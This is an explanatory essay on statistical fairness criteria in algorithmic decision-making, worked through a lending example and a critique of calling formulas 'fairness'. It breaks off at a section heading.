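# Statistical definitions of fairness and their moral meaning

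## Predictions about people and the rates used to compare groups

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions based on an algorithm's predictions about people are fair. Banks use such predictions in lending, employers in hiring, and courts in bail and parole decisions. Much of the technical literature focuses on a few formulas. Each compares groups, such as men and women, by a rate, such as how often the algorithm selects members of each group or how often it makes errors about them. Researchers commonly call these formulas "definitions of fairness". Critics, including the computer scientists Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, object that such names introduce moral claims without argument. A more neutral name is *statistical criteria*.

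In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers on educational testing already knew formulas similar to the fairness criteria now used in machine learning, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) note in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness. The chapter reduces the dozens of criteria now in print to three basic ones, called independence, separation and sufficiency. This scheme is still the usual one. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026), for example, starts from it.

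### From a prediction to a decision

Suppose a lender wants to know which applicants would repay a loan. It can't observe this when the application arrives. It has a file on each applicant, with income, credit history and so on, and an algorithm, fitted to the records of past borrowers, that turns the file into a guess. Four symbols cover what matters:

- *A* is the group an applicant belongs to.
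- *Y* is the outcome: 1 if the applicant would repay, 0 if not.
- *R* is the risk score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that *Y* = 1. (In lending a high score is good news, despite the name.)
- *Ŷ*, read "Y-hat", is the prediction: 1 for "will repay", 0 for "won't".

The usual way to get from *R* to *Ŷ* is to pick a threshold *t* and set *Ŷ* = 1 whenever *R* is above it. If the scores are as good as the data allow, a threshold of 1/2 gives the fewest mistakes, which is best for the lender when both kinds of mistake cost it the same. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan will want a higher threshold.

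Whoever builds the system also has to decide what the outcome *Y* stands for. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) used FICO credit score data that counted people as in default if they fell at least 90 days behind on any one account over the following 18 to 24 months. By that measure, the common cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans corresponds to a default rate of 18%, while the chance of default on a single new loan at the same cutoff is only about 2%. Treating *Y* as yes-or-no is a simplification too, since real lenders sort people into credit tiers. Grazioso and colleagues found that forcing many-valued decisions into two categories distorts the gaps an audit measures.

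A prediction can inform different decisions, or none. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that the same algorithm can be put to good or bad uses, or merely satisfy curiosity. In criminal justice, a "high risk" label may bring a longer sentence or extra support. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, therefore distinguishes penal uses from a tool that US federal courts use to plan supervision after conviction, where the label may bring support. For simplicity, the lender here approves everyone with *Ŷ* = 1 and rejects everyone else, so *Ŷ* stands for both the prediction and the decision.

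### One lender, two groups

The lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In the first group (*A* = *a*), 50 would repay, and in the second (*A* = *b*), 20 would. The lender approves 50 people from the first group, of whom 40 repay, and 20 from the second, of whom 16 repay.

| First group | Would repay (*Y* = 1) | Would not repay (*Y* = 0) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved (*Ŷ* = 1) | 40 | 10 | 50 |
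| Rejected (*Ŷ* = 0) | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

| Second group | Would repay (*Y* = 1) | Would not repay (*Y* = 0) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved (*Ŷ* = 1) | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Rejected (*Ŷ* = 0) | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Statisticians call a table like this a confusion matrix. A real lender could fill in only the top row, because nobody sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) discusses this problem under the name "selective labels". The example assumes numbers for the bottom row. It also treats the counts as the true proportions in a large population, so none of the results below are due to small samples.

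Each of the standard rates is a fraction of cells in these tables, and the thing to watch is the denominator.

| Rate | What it measures | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | Would repay, out of all applicants | 50/100 = 0.5 | 20/100 = 0.2 |
| Selection rate | Approved, out of all applicants | 50/100 = 0.5 | 20/100 = 0.2 |
| True positive rate | Approved, out of those who would repay | 40/50 = 0.8 | 16/20 = 0.8 |
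| False positive rate | Approved, out of those who would not repay | 10/50 = 0.2 | 4/80 = 0.05 |
| Positive predictive value | Would repay, out of those approved | 40/50 = 0.8 | 16/20 = 0.8 |
| Negative predictive value | Would not repay, out of those rejected | 40/50 = 0.8 | 76/80 = 0.95 |

The true positive rate and the positive predictive value are different quantities, but they are equal here because the lender happens to approve exactly as many people in each group as would repay. If it had approved 60 people from the first group and 45 of them had repaid, the true positive rate would be 45/50, or 0.9, and the positive predictive value would be 45/60, or 0.75.

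### Two ways to get the false positive rate wrong

The false positive rate is the share of *actual negatives* who are wrongly predicted to be positive. For the lender, it is the fraction of people who got a loan among those who would not repay. Hedden, Chouldechova, and Hardt and colleagues all define it this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* instead defines it as the number of people wrongly predicted to have the trait divided by the number *predicted* to have it. That quantity is the false discovery rate, which equals 1 minus the positive predictive value.

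With the Encyclopedia's wording, the lender's figures are 10/50 and 4/20, or 0.2 in both groups, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the false positive rates are equal. The rate in the first group is four times the rate in the second. The entry also contrasts equal false positive rates with equal predictive values, but under its own wording the two would not differ, because two groups with the same positive predictive value must have the same false discovery rate.

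A subtler problem is that these rates depend on which outcome is coded as "positive". The tables above code repayment as 1. Barocas and colleagues warn that work on loan default often codes default as the positive class, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative. Under that coding, a false positive is a creditworthy person whom the lender rejects. The false positive rates are then equal, at 10/50 and 4/20, and the positive predictive values differ instead, at 0.8 and 0.95. So someone could truthfully report, from the same 200 applications, that this lender's false positive rates are equal or that they are unequal. In its case study of credit scores, the textbook mistakenly describes the false positive rate as the rate of predicted *negative* performance among people who performed well, which is the false negative rate under the coding it uses there.

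### The three criteria

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". If *Ŷ* ⊥ *A*, knowing someone's group doesn't change the probability of any prediction about that person. Here "independent" means only this and has no moral content. A vertical bar means "among people with the same value of", so *Ŷ* ⊥ *A* | *Y* means that prediction and group are independent among people with the same actual outcome.

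**Independence** is the condition

*Ŷ* ⊥ *A*

For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal selection rates: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *b*). It is also called statistical parity or demographic parity. The lender fails it because its selection rates are 0.5 and 0.2. To raise the second group's rate to 0.5, the lender would have to approve 30 more people from that group, but only 4 of the 80 it turned down would repay.

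**Separation** is the condition

*Ŷ* ⊥ *A* | *Y*

Under separation, people with the same actual outcome have the same chance of approval, whichever group they belong to. The groups must have equal true positive rates (approvals among those who would repay) and equal false positive rates (approvals among those who would not). Hardt and colleagues introduced this condition as "equalized odds", and called the weaker condition that only the true positive rates match "equal opportunity". The lender meets the weaker condition, since an applicant who would repay has a 0.8 chance of a loan in either group. It fails separation because an applicant who would not repay has a 0.2 chance in the first group and a 0.05 chance in the second.

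**Sufficiency** swaps the two variables:

*Y* ⊥ *A* | *Ŷ*

Sufficiency requires that people with the same prediction have the same chance of repaying, whichever group they belong to. The name comes from statistics and doesn't mean that meeting this requirement is enough for fairness. *Fairmetrics* (2025), a paper documenting a software package for these comparisons, explains that once you know someone's prediction, knowing their group doesn't help you predict the outcome any better.

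The lender fails sufficiency, even though four in five approved applicants repay in both groups, an equality Chouldechova calls "predictive parity". Sufficiency also covers rejected applicants, of whom 20% would have repaid in the first group and 5% in the second. Among rejected applicants, then, group membership still helps predict repayment. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes equal positive predictive values, equal false omission rates (the share of rejected people who would have turned out positive) and sufficiency itself, which for a yes-or-no prediction requires both equalities.

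Separation and sufficiency use the same cells but sort people differently. Mitchell and colleagues connect the difference to two points of view. A loan applicant who would repay may care how others who would repay are faring, and separation compares those people. The loan officer knows only the prediction, and sufficiency compares people with the same prediction. The lender couldn't have satisfied both criteria without avoiding every bad loan, because its two groups have different base rates.

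### The same lender, seen through its scores

All three criteria apply to the risk score as well as to the yes-or-no prediction, with *R* in place of *Ŷ*. The answers can change. Suppose the lender's algorithm gives out only three scores, and the lender approves everyone above 0.5:

| Score *R* | First group: applicants | Of whom would repay | Second group: applicants | Of whom would repay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
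| 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

These scores reproduce the earlier tables exactly. They are also *calibrated within groups*, meaning that in every group, the share of people with a given score who turn out positive equals that score. In both groups, one in five applicants who score 0.2 would repay. Barocas and colleagues prove that calibration within groups implies sufficiency, and that any score that meets sufficiency can be calibrated just by relabelling its values. They add that ordinary machine learning tends to produce roughly calibrated scores without anyone aiming for them, as long as group membership is in the data or can be inferred from it.

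So the lender's scores meet sufficiency but its decisions don't, because the threshold rejects everyone who scored 0.2 or 0 without distinguishing between them. In the first group, all the rejected applicants scored 0.2, while in the second, three quarters of them scored 0. A claim that a system "is calibrated" or "satisfies sufficiency" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether it applies to the scores or to the decisions based on them.

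### What the tables leave open

Hedden lists eight criteria that researchers have proposed for yes-or-no predictions. The lender meets three: equal false negative rates, equal positive predictive values, and an equal ratio of predicted to actual positives (1 in both groups). It fails the other five, including equal overall error rates, where the second group does better, with 8 mistakes per 100 applicants compared with 20 in the first.

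Two groups, two outcomes and two predictions give eight cells, and the numbers in those cells determine whether each criterion for *Ŷ* above is met. Barocas and colleagues call such criteria "observational" and point out that they make no reference to the decision maker's intent, how the algorithm works or what the decisions do to people. The tables don't show why fewer people in the second group would repay, or what happened to the four creditworthy applicants in that group who were denied loans. The tables by themselves therefore don't settle whether the lender was fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the literature on algorithmic fairness "has a hole at its very center" because its writers so seldom say what they think fairness requires.

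## Statistical independence and what it leaves out

Independence is the simplest of the three criteria and uses the least information. To check separation or sufficiency, an auditor needs to know who would actually repay. Independence makes no use of the actual outcome, as *Fair Models in Credit* (2023) points out, so the auditor needs only each applicant's group and the lender's decision. This makes it fairly easy to see what the criterion contains and what someone has to add before calling a decision fair.

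### The exact condition

Independence requires the same selection rate, P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*), in every group. That rate must then also be the overall rate, P(*Ŷ* = 1), and multiplying both by the group's share of the population gives an equivalent version:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 and *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1) × P(*A* = *a*), for every group *a*

The left side is the *joint probability*, the share of all applicants who belong to group *a* and get approved. The right side is the product of the two separate probabilities. The lender from the previous section approved 70 of its 200 applicants, and half the applicants came from each group. The product is therefore 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175, or 35 approvals per group, but the lender approved 50 applicants from one group and 20 from the other.

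Independence is symmetric, so if knowing someone's group doesn't help you guess whether they got a loan, knowing that they got a loan doesn't help you guess their group. Each group's share of the approved applicants then equals its share of all applicants. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that "demographic population representativity" is the same condition. If a risk score is independent of group, so is any decision that applies one threshold to everyone, but *Classification* notes that separate thresholds for each group may break the independence.

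*Fairness in KI-Systemen* (2023), a German-language overview, states that the concept of independence here is mathematical and concerns equal probabilities. This clarification is useful because people who call a decision "independent of race" usually mean that race played no role in it, which the formula doesn't require. A lender can make its decisions statistically independent of group by looking at each applicant's group membership and filling a quota of 35 approvals per group.

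### A loaded die

Derr and Williamson (2025), in *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning*, use a die to show how little the formula requires. The two events are rolling a 1 or 2 and rolling a 2 or 3. On a fair die each has probability 1/3, so the product of their probabilities is 1/9. Both events happen only when the die shows a 2, which has probability 1/6, so they are dependent. Learning that the roll was a 2 or 3 raises the chance that it was a 1 or 2 from 1/3 to 1/2.

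If the die is loaded so that it shows only 2 and 3, equally often, the same two events become independent. The event {1, 2} then has probability 1/2, the event {2, 3} has probability 1, and the probability of both is 1/2, which is the product of the two.

This example is trivial, since {2, 3} is now certain to happen and every event is independent of an event that is certain. A less extreme die also works. Suppose 1, 2 and 3 each have probability 1/4, and 4, 5 and 6 each have probability 1/12. Both events then have probability 1/2. They happen together only on a 2, which has probability 1/4, the product of the two.

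The two events are the same sets of faces on all three dice, and only the probabilities differ. Derr and Williamson contrast this with an older idea from the mathematician Abraham de Moivre, who wrote that two events are independent "when they have no connexion one with the other". The modern definition, which comes from Andrey Kolmogorov's axioms of 1933, is an equation between three numbers and has no term for a connection. The equation may hold because two processes have nothing to do with each other, or because someone has adjusted one of the numbers to make it hold, as the lender with the quota did.

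### Three ways to approve 35 people from each group

Suppose the lender satisfies independence while keeping its total of 70 approvals, so it approves 35 people from each group. It still has to choose which 35. It could rank the applicants in each group by how likely they are to repay and approve the top 35. (Assume for now that it can rank them perfectly.) It could also hold a lottery in each group, or rank the first group and hold a lottery in the second.

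| Procedure | First group: approved | Of whom would repay | Second group: approved | Of whom would repay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking in both groups | 35 | 35 | 35 | 20 |
| Lottery in both groups | 35 | 17.5 | 35 | 7 |
| Ranking in the first, lottery in the second | 35 | 35 | 35 | 7 |

The lottery figures are averages. The second group has only 20 people who would repay, so under ranking the lender approves all of them and then 15 who wouldn't.

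All three procedures satisfy independence exactly, because in each the lender approves 35 applicants and rejects 65 from each group. An auditor who has only those four counts can't tell which procedure the lender used, but the choice changes some applicants' chances. A member of the second group who would repay is certain to get a loan if the lender ranks both groups, but has only a 35% chance under the mixed procedure. A member of the first group who would repay has a 70% chance under either procedure.

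The mixed procedure also distorts the lender's records, since a lender sees repayments only from people it lends to. If it used a lottery in both groups, its records would show that 50% of borrowers in the first group repay and 20% in the second, which are the true base rates. With the mixed procedure, they would show 100% and 20%. *Classification* gives the similar example of a company that hires at the same rate in two groups but selects carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The people it selects carelessly do worse, and their group acquires a bad track record.

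### Why a perfect predictor fails the test

If a lender could foresee who would repay and approved exactly those people, it would approve 50 from the first group and 20 from the second, which violates independence. In general, if *Ŷ* = *Y*, then *Ŷ* ⊥ *A* holds only if *Y* ⊥ *A*, meaning the base rates are equal.

The gap in base rates also makes some mistakes unavoidable. If the lender approves *n* people from each group, it makes at least |*n* − 50| mistakes in the first group and |*n* − 20| in the second, for a total of at least 30. If it ranks both groups, it makes exactly 30, turning away 15 creditworthy people in the first group and making 15 bad loans in the second.

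Hardt and colleagues count this against independence as a fairness criterion, because a perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory". That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic. The objection depends on assuming that being able to repay is what gives someone a claim to a loan, and that the reasons fewer people in one group would repay don't create any obligation for the lender. Someone who rejects either assumption can accept the same numbers and draw a different conclusion.

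*When fairness metrics fail* (2024) treats fairness as the absence of disadvantage and shows that independence between prediction and group isn't enough to guarantee it. Requiring the pair of outcome and prediction to be independent of group does guarantee it, although the paper finds this condition stricter than necessary. This lender can't meet the stricter condition anyway, because it would require equal base rates across groups.

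### The argument in three steps

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) imagines a company telling a judge that it has mathematically proven its algorithm to be fair. The algorithm does meet one of the main mathematical definitions. Suppose the definition is independence, and the company is the lender that ranks one group and draws lots in the other. There is nothing wrong with its proof. The following argument explains why the judge still can't conclude that the lending is fair:

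1. The joint distribution of prediction and group settles whether independence holds.
2. Whether a decision is fair can also depend on the reasons for it, the qualifications of the people it affects, its consequences and the history behind it.
3. So the statement that independence holds is not a verdict on fairness, and it doesn't entail one.

One statement entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. If independence entailed fairness, every procedure that satisfies it would be fair, so one unfair procedure that satisfies independence is enough to show that it doesn't. The mixed procedure is a counterexample for anyone who thinks it unfair to assess applicants in one group on their merits while drawing lots in the other. If that judgment is right, "independence holds" is true in this case and "the lending is fair" is false, so the two statements can't be the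 same claim.

This is weaker than the general thesis that no set of facts ever entails a moral verdict. Someone could accept all three steps and still believe that a complete account of the lender's motives, methods and effects would settle whether it acted fairly. Group and prediction alone are far too few facts to settle that.

Would more variables fix this? Hardt and colleagues prove a result that suggests adding the outcome isn't enough. They describe two situations:

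- In one, the groups have different repayment rates, and the lender has a feature, such as financial activity, that is related to group only through repayment. The most accurate score combines this feature with an adjustment for the applicant's group.
- In the other, the chance of repayment depends only on wealth, and wealth differs between the groups. The most accurate score is simply wealth.

Hardt and colleagues think that the score with the group adjustment seems to profile people, whereas the wealth score doesn't seem discriminatory. They choose probabilities that give group, outcome and score the same joint distribution in both situations, so any test that uses only those three variables must give the same result for both scores. Unlike the mixed lender example, neither score satisfies independence, but the comparison shows that other criteria based only on the joint distribution can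 also miss differences that matter to a judgement of fairness.

### Choosing the groups

Some people will object that the first premise makes the criterion look more neutral than it is, because somebody has to decide which groups to compare, who belongs to the population and which data to use. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) describes fairness metrics as choices rather than objective facts. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) argues that the usual methods treat attributes such as race as fixed, when they are partly products of institutions and of relations between people. It also argues that choosing which outcome to predict involves contested value judgements.

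These choices change the answer. Suppose each of the lender's two groups has 50 men and 50 women. The lender approves 30 men and 5 women from the first group, and 5 men and 30 women from the second. The selection rate is 0.35 for each group and for each sex, but within the first group it is 0.6 for men and 0.1 for women. An auditor who checks only by group or only by sex will report that independence holds, and will miss the gap of 50 percentage points that appears when all four combinations are checked. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) make the general point in *Fairness Through Awareness* that equal rates between groups don't guarantee equal rates between subsets of those groups.

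The choice of population also matters. If the lender's town has 200 adults in the first group and 1,000 in the second, then 35 loans to each group reach 17.5% of adults in the first and 3.5% in the second. Whether to count adults or applicants depends partly on whether the lender influenced who applied.

But I don't think any of this contradicts the premise, which is about the formula once someone has specified the groups, the population and the decision.

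Two auditors can agree on every rate in the last two paragraphs and still disagree about which groups deserve comparison. They cannot settle this disagreement using the equation.

*Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) considers what mix of people a system should produce when it generates people, such as fictional characters, from prompts that leave their demographics open. It finds that none of thirteen formal fairness conditions yields a target mix. Independence, for instance, requires a group label and a decision for each case, and a prompt has neither.

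The objection does show that people make a value judgement when they use the criterion. When a bank reports that its lending satisfies independence by race, the bank or a regulator has judged that race is worth checking. That judgement is often a good one, but it isn't a judgement that the lending was fair. An auditor could choose the groups for excellent moral reasons and still find equal selection rates at the mixed lender.

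### When equal shares seem to be enough

The second premise faces a different challenge, because in some settings fairness may require only equal shares. Suppose a town has 70 free concert tickets and 200 residents who want one, 100 from each of two neighbourhoods. Nobody has a better claim than anybody else. Giving 35 tickets to each neighbourhood looks fair, and it would be odd to ask about qualifications. *Classification* mentions a similar argument for independence, that all groups have an equal claim to acceptance and so should get proportional shares.

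But the work here is done by the claim that nobody has a better claim than anybody else, and that is a moral premise.

If the tickets were donor kidneys and the 200 residents were patients whose needs differed, a 35–35 split might be quite unfair, even though the equation is the same. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) describes how getting from the concept of fairness to a metric requires adopting a particular account of fairness, such as John Rawls's, and how that choice needs its own defence. People have proposed moral premises that favour independence, and *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) examines some of the reasons for enforcing it. The equation can support a verdict on fairness only when combined with such a premise.

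Even for the concert tickets, equal shares aren't quite enough for fairness. If the official in charge gives each neighbourhood's 35 tickets to personal friends, the shares are equal, but the other residents still have a legitimate complaint. At most, equal shares make the allocation fair *between the neighbourhoods*.

One could also try to narrow the second premise by narrowing the meaning of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes complaints that someone was treated worse than others from complaints that someone wasn't treated as they should have been, and notes that some scholars regard only the first kind as being about fairness. The mixed lender is still open to a complaint of that kind, because creditworthy applicants in the first group had twice the chance of a loan that creditworthy applicants in the second group had. Independence doesn't compare the creditworthy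 applicants in the two groups.

The second premise requires only that something beyond the selection rates can matter, so people can accept it while disagreeing about what else matters. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that researchers should study how automated decisions change people's welfare, and how the gains and losses are distributed between and within groups. On that approach, a loan's effect on the borrower matters, and a loan that ends in default may leave someone worse off than a rejection. The mixed lender makes 28 bad loans in the second group, on average, and none in the first. Someone else who accepts the premise may care less about welfare and more about motive, and want to know whether the lender drew lots out of contempt or because it had no useful records on the second group.

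### Von Mises and the choice of what counts as random

Derr and Williamson take an unusual approach to the choice of groups, using the theory of randomness. They summarize their result as "Randomness is fairness. Fairness is randomness." Their argument relies on the theory of probability that Richard von Mises proposed in 1919, which starts from long sequences of observations.

Von Mises called an endless sequence of coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, a *collective* if it meets two conditions. First, the share of 1s must approach a limit, which is then the probability of a 1. Second, the limit must be the same among the tosses picked out by a *selection rule*, such as "every third toss". A gambler who bets only on every third toss then does no better in the long run than one who bets on all of them. The sequence is random *relative to* the specified set of selection rules.

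Decisions on a line of loan applicants can be written as a sequence, with 1 for each approval and 0 for each rejection. "Look only at applicants from the second group" is then a selection rule. If the share of 1s among those applicants is the same as in the whole sequence, the sequence is random relative to that rule and also satisfies independence for that group, because the two conditions are the same. Derr and Williamson define fairness toward a set of groups this way, so their proposition that fairness and randomness are equivalent follows directly from the definitions. (For separation, one first picks out the applicants with the same actual outcome.) *Independence Properties of Algorithmically Random Sequences* credits the link between relative randomness and independence to the logician Michiel van Lambalgen. Derr and Williamson add the application to groups of people.

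A sequence can be random relative to *every* rule only in trivial cases, such as when the lender approves everybody or nobody. This is because one of those rules picks out exactly the people who got approved, and among them the share of approvals is 1. Derr and Williamson conclude that "perfectly fair" data, independent of every possible group, either doesn't exist or is useless. Somebody has to decide which rules count, and in this setting choosing the rules is the same as choosing the groups.

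Von Mises tried to exclude rules like the one that picks out the approvals. *Randomness* (2015) explains that he did not allow a selection to depend on the attributes of the elements it selects. This left open which of the remaining rules to allow, and according to *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness II* (2019), he saw no canonical choice.

Later mathematicians did propose some. Alonzo Church suggested allowing only rules that a computer could follow. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) shows that this is not strict enough, because some sequences pass every such rule even though their running share of 1s never drops below a half, which contradicts a standard law of probability. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf gave a stricter definition that excludes these sequences. There is therefore at least one serious candidate for a universal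 definition of randomness, and Derr and Williamson have to explain why it doesn't give us a universal definition of fairness.

Their answer is that a sequence that is random in Martin-Löf's sense would be "fair" to every group that a certain type of computable rule can pick out. It is unclear why those groups should matter morally, and unclear whether men or women even form such a group. This seems right to me,

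 and it is the part of the paper that most helps the three-step argument. A mathematician can have good reasons to prefer one set of selection rules, and those reasons don't carry over into moral reasons to protect one set of groups.

The paper offers less support beyond that point. The mixed lender's decisions are random relative to its two groups, and so "fair" by Derr and Williamson's definition. But they don't mean their slogan literally. If it were literally true, independence would be a moral notion and the argument would fail. They write that statistical independence is not equivalent to fairness in general, and that the equivalence holds only because of the "very reductionist perspective on fairness" in machine learning. The slogan equates two formulas, one of which was already called "fairness". Applying their infinite sequences to a real lender's 200 applicants also relies on their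 assumption, which they call debatable, that the frequencies in a long enough sequence are close to the limit.

They also go too far in the other direction when they write that any definition of randomness is an ethical choice. Their own example of relative randomness, a colony of penguins in which some have flu, is a counterexample. Flu is random relative to sex if it is equally common among penguins of the selected sex and in the colony as a whole. This is the same equation as the one for loan approvals, with flu in place of approval and sex in place of group. Nobody has treated the penguins fairly or unfairly, and a biologist who picks sex as the attribute to check has made no ethical choice. The lending case differs because a lender decides how to treat people who have claims on how it decides, and the equation includes neither the lender nor those claims.

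## Suggestive definitions

Derr and Williamson could write "Fairness is randomness" only because computer scientists had already named one of the two formulas "fairness". In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) list this kind of naming among their own field's bad habits. They wrote the paper for the Machine Learning Debates workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and *ACM Queue* also published a version.

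The paper describes four trends. Researchers present speculation as explanation. They change several parts of a system at once and don't find out which change improved it. They use mathematics to impress readers instead of informing them, which the paper calls *mathiness*. And they misuse language, through *suggestive definitions*, *overloaded technical terms* and *suitcase words*. Lipton and Steinhardt give examples but don't count how common each fault is, and they say their belief that the trends are growing is speculation.

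### Four faults that look alike

An author makes a suggestive definition by coining a technical term whose everyday meaning brings in connotations the author hasn't argued for. One of the paper's examples is "reading comprehension", which once named a grand challenge for artificial intelligence and came to mean making accurate predictions on specific datasets. Researchers have also named techniques "curiosity" and "fear". Lipton was responsible for "fear", as he and Steinhardt note in *ACM Queue*.

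Overloading gives a new meaning to a word that already has an exact technical one. A convolution mixes each value in a signal with its neighbours, and *deconvolution* reverses the mixing. Deep learning researchers now also use "deconvolution" for the transpose convolution, a different operation that doesn't recover the original signal. The word has no everyday meaning, so this is unlikely to mislead the public, but it can mislead engineers who know the older use. One paper used the phrase "upconvolution (deconvolution)" to reduce this confusion. Suggestive names, by contrast, are most likely to mislead people who know least about the field.

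Lipton and Steinhardt borrow the term "suitcase word" from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky for a word that combines several meanings. Researchers have no agreed meaning for "interpretability", so two papers that seem to disagree about it may be discussing different things. "Bias" causes the same problem in the fairness literature, where it might mean a systematic error in an estimate, a prejudice, or any gap between groups. This confusion can arise without anyone redefining the word, because people already use it in several senses.

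Mathiness concerns the link between a paper's prose and its formulas. The word comes from the economist Paul Romer, who complained of "slippage between statements in natural language versus formal language". One example is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. It reports strong results on practical problems and adds a theorem about convex problems, a simpler class that doesn't include most neural networks. The proof also turned out to be wrong.

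An author can commit mathiness with neutral terms. But a correct theorem about a formula called "fairness" can easily combine mathiness with a suggestive definition, because readers may think the theorem proves a moral conclusion when it doesn't. The judge in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* would make this mistake by accepting the company's mathematical proof as proof of fair treatment.

Lipton and Steinhardt discuss the vocabulary of fairness research under suggestive definitions, but they also write that it "overloads" terms from legal doctrine, and they give "bias" as an example of a suitcase word. All three descriptions seem right, for different words. "Disparate impact" has a technical meaning in law, so using it for an equation is overloading, while "fairness" is an everyday word of praise, so using it for an equation is suggestive. Each problem needs a different remedy. Someone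 who borrows a legal term should explain how the formula departs from the law, someone who says "bias" should specify which kind, and someone who calls a formula "fairness" should argue that the name fits.

### From a formula to a verdict

Consider again the lender that approves 35 applicants from each group by ranking the first group and drawing lots in the second. A suggestive definition can lead from its equal selection rates to a moral verdict as follows:

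1. A researcher writes down the condition *Ŷ* ⊥ *A* and calls any decision that meets it "fair". At this point "fair" is only a label, and "formula-fair" would do just as well.
2. The lender truthfully reports that its decisions are fair in this sense. A reader carries over the ordinary meaning of the word, along with what ordinarily follows from it, such as that the rejected applicants have no legitimate complaint.
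3. Nobody has argued that formula-fair lending is fair. The reader's inference needs that premise, but its absence is hard to notice because the same word appears on both sides.
4. Other researchers take up the name. If they keep it, they pass on the confusion. If they replace it, readers may not realize that the old and new names refer to the same condition.

Logicians call the shift in the second step *equivocation*. People may use a word however they like as long as they announce it, so the first step contains nothing false. The error is drawing a conclusion that the announced definition doesn't support.

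Lipton and Steinhardt describe the fourth step as a trap, in which each later paper "has no choice but to confuse its readers". This is a bit too strong, because an author can give the old name once, state the formula, warn readers not to infer anything from the name, and then use a plainer term. But renaming causes problems too. The condition on selection rates already has three names, and even drier names such as "independence" and "sufficiency" have misleading everyday meanings.

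Researchers who write about language models have the same difficulty. The overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses what to call an AI system that imitates a particular person. Voinea and colleagues proposed replacing "digital twin" and similar names with "AI Simulation of an Individual Mind". The new name makes clear that the system is an imitation, but it still includes the word "mind". The overview recommends naming systems after the specific capacities they have demonstrated. The equivalent for the lender would be "equal selection rates", which is hard to misunderstand.

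### The passage on fairness

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* criticizes fairness research in only two sentences. It observes that recent papers use terms from complex legal doctrine, such as "disparate impact", to name simple equations about statistical parity. It says this has produced a literature in which "fairness", "opportunity" and "discrimination" "denote simple statistics of predictive models". According to the paper, this confuses researchers, who "become oblivious to the difference", and policymakers, who get the wrong idea about how easy it is to build ethical requirements into machine learning.

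Researchers and policymakers make separate mistakes here. The researchers lose track of what fairness is. A researcher who has made selection rates equal may report that the system is now fair and go on to study how much this reduced accuracy, without asking whether the lender should have treated anybody differently. A policymaker could understand fairness well and still underestimate the work involved. Our lender can equalize its selection rates in an afternoon by changing a threshold, but it would need longer to find out why fewer people in the second group would repay, and whether it owes them anything for that reason.

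The passage is short partly because it reports an argument about legal terms that Lipton and Steinhardt attribute to a paper by Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley. They don't quote a paper on fairness that makes the mistake or name a policymaker who was misled, although they quote freely from papers on other subjects. They thank Moritz Hardt, who had introduced the term "equal opportunity" with Price and Srebro, for his comments, so he had a chance to object.

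For all four trends, the basic remedy is "don't do it". Lipton and Steinhardt also have several more specific suggestions:

- Authors should ask whether they would rely on their own explanation to make predictions or get a system to work.
- Authors should be clear about which problems remain open.
- Reviewers should ask whether they would have accepted the paper if its authors had done a worse job.
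- Conferences should make room for critical papers, because algorithms and experiments can't settle whether a problem was worth posing.
- Survey writers should strip out exaggerated claims and "change anthropomorphic names to sober alternatives".

Only the last one deals directly with names, and "fairness" isn't an anthropomorphic name in the way "curiosity" is. The test of relying on an explanation doesn't help much either, because a formula can reliably equalize selection rates whether or not equal rates are fair. A better test for a moral word might be whether the researcher would accept the formula as an answer from a bank that had just rejected them.

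Lipton and Steinhardt don't claim to give a balanced view. They list their own papers among the offenders and say that a paper can have one of the faults they describe without being a bad paper. They don't want to remove all suggestive language, because a properly qualified comparison can be a source of ideas. They also accept suitcase words in ordinary speech and as names for aspirations, such as a university department called "artificial intelligence". They acknowledge that high standards might slow research down or keep out unusual ideas, and they present their advice as heuristics that authors should set aside if an idea can't be shared otherwise.

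These concessions make the complaint more modest than the word "misuse" suggests, because they allow a paper to call a formula "fairness" if it explains the connection and acknowledges its limits.

### McDermott's meaningless symbols

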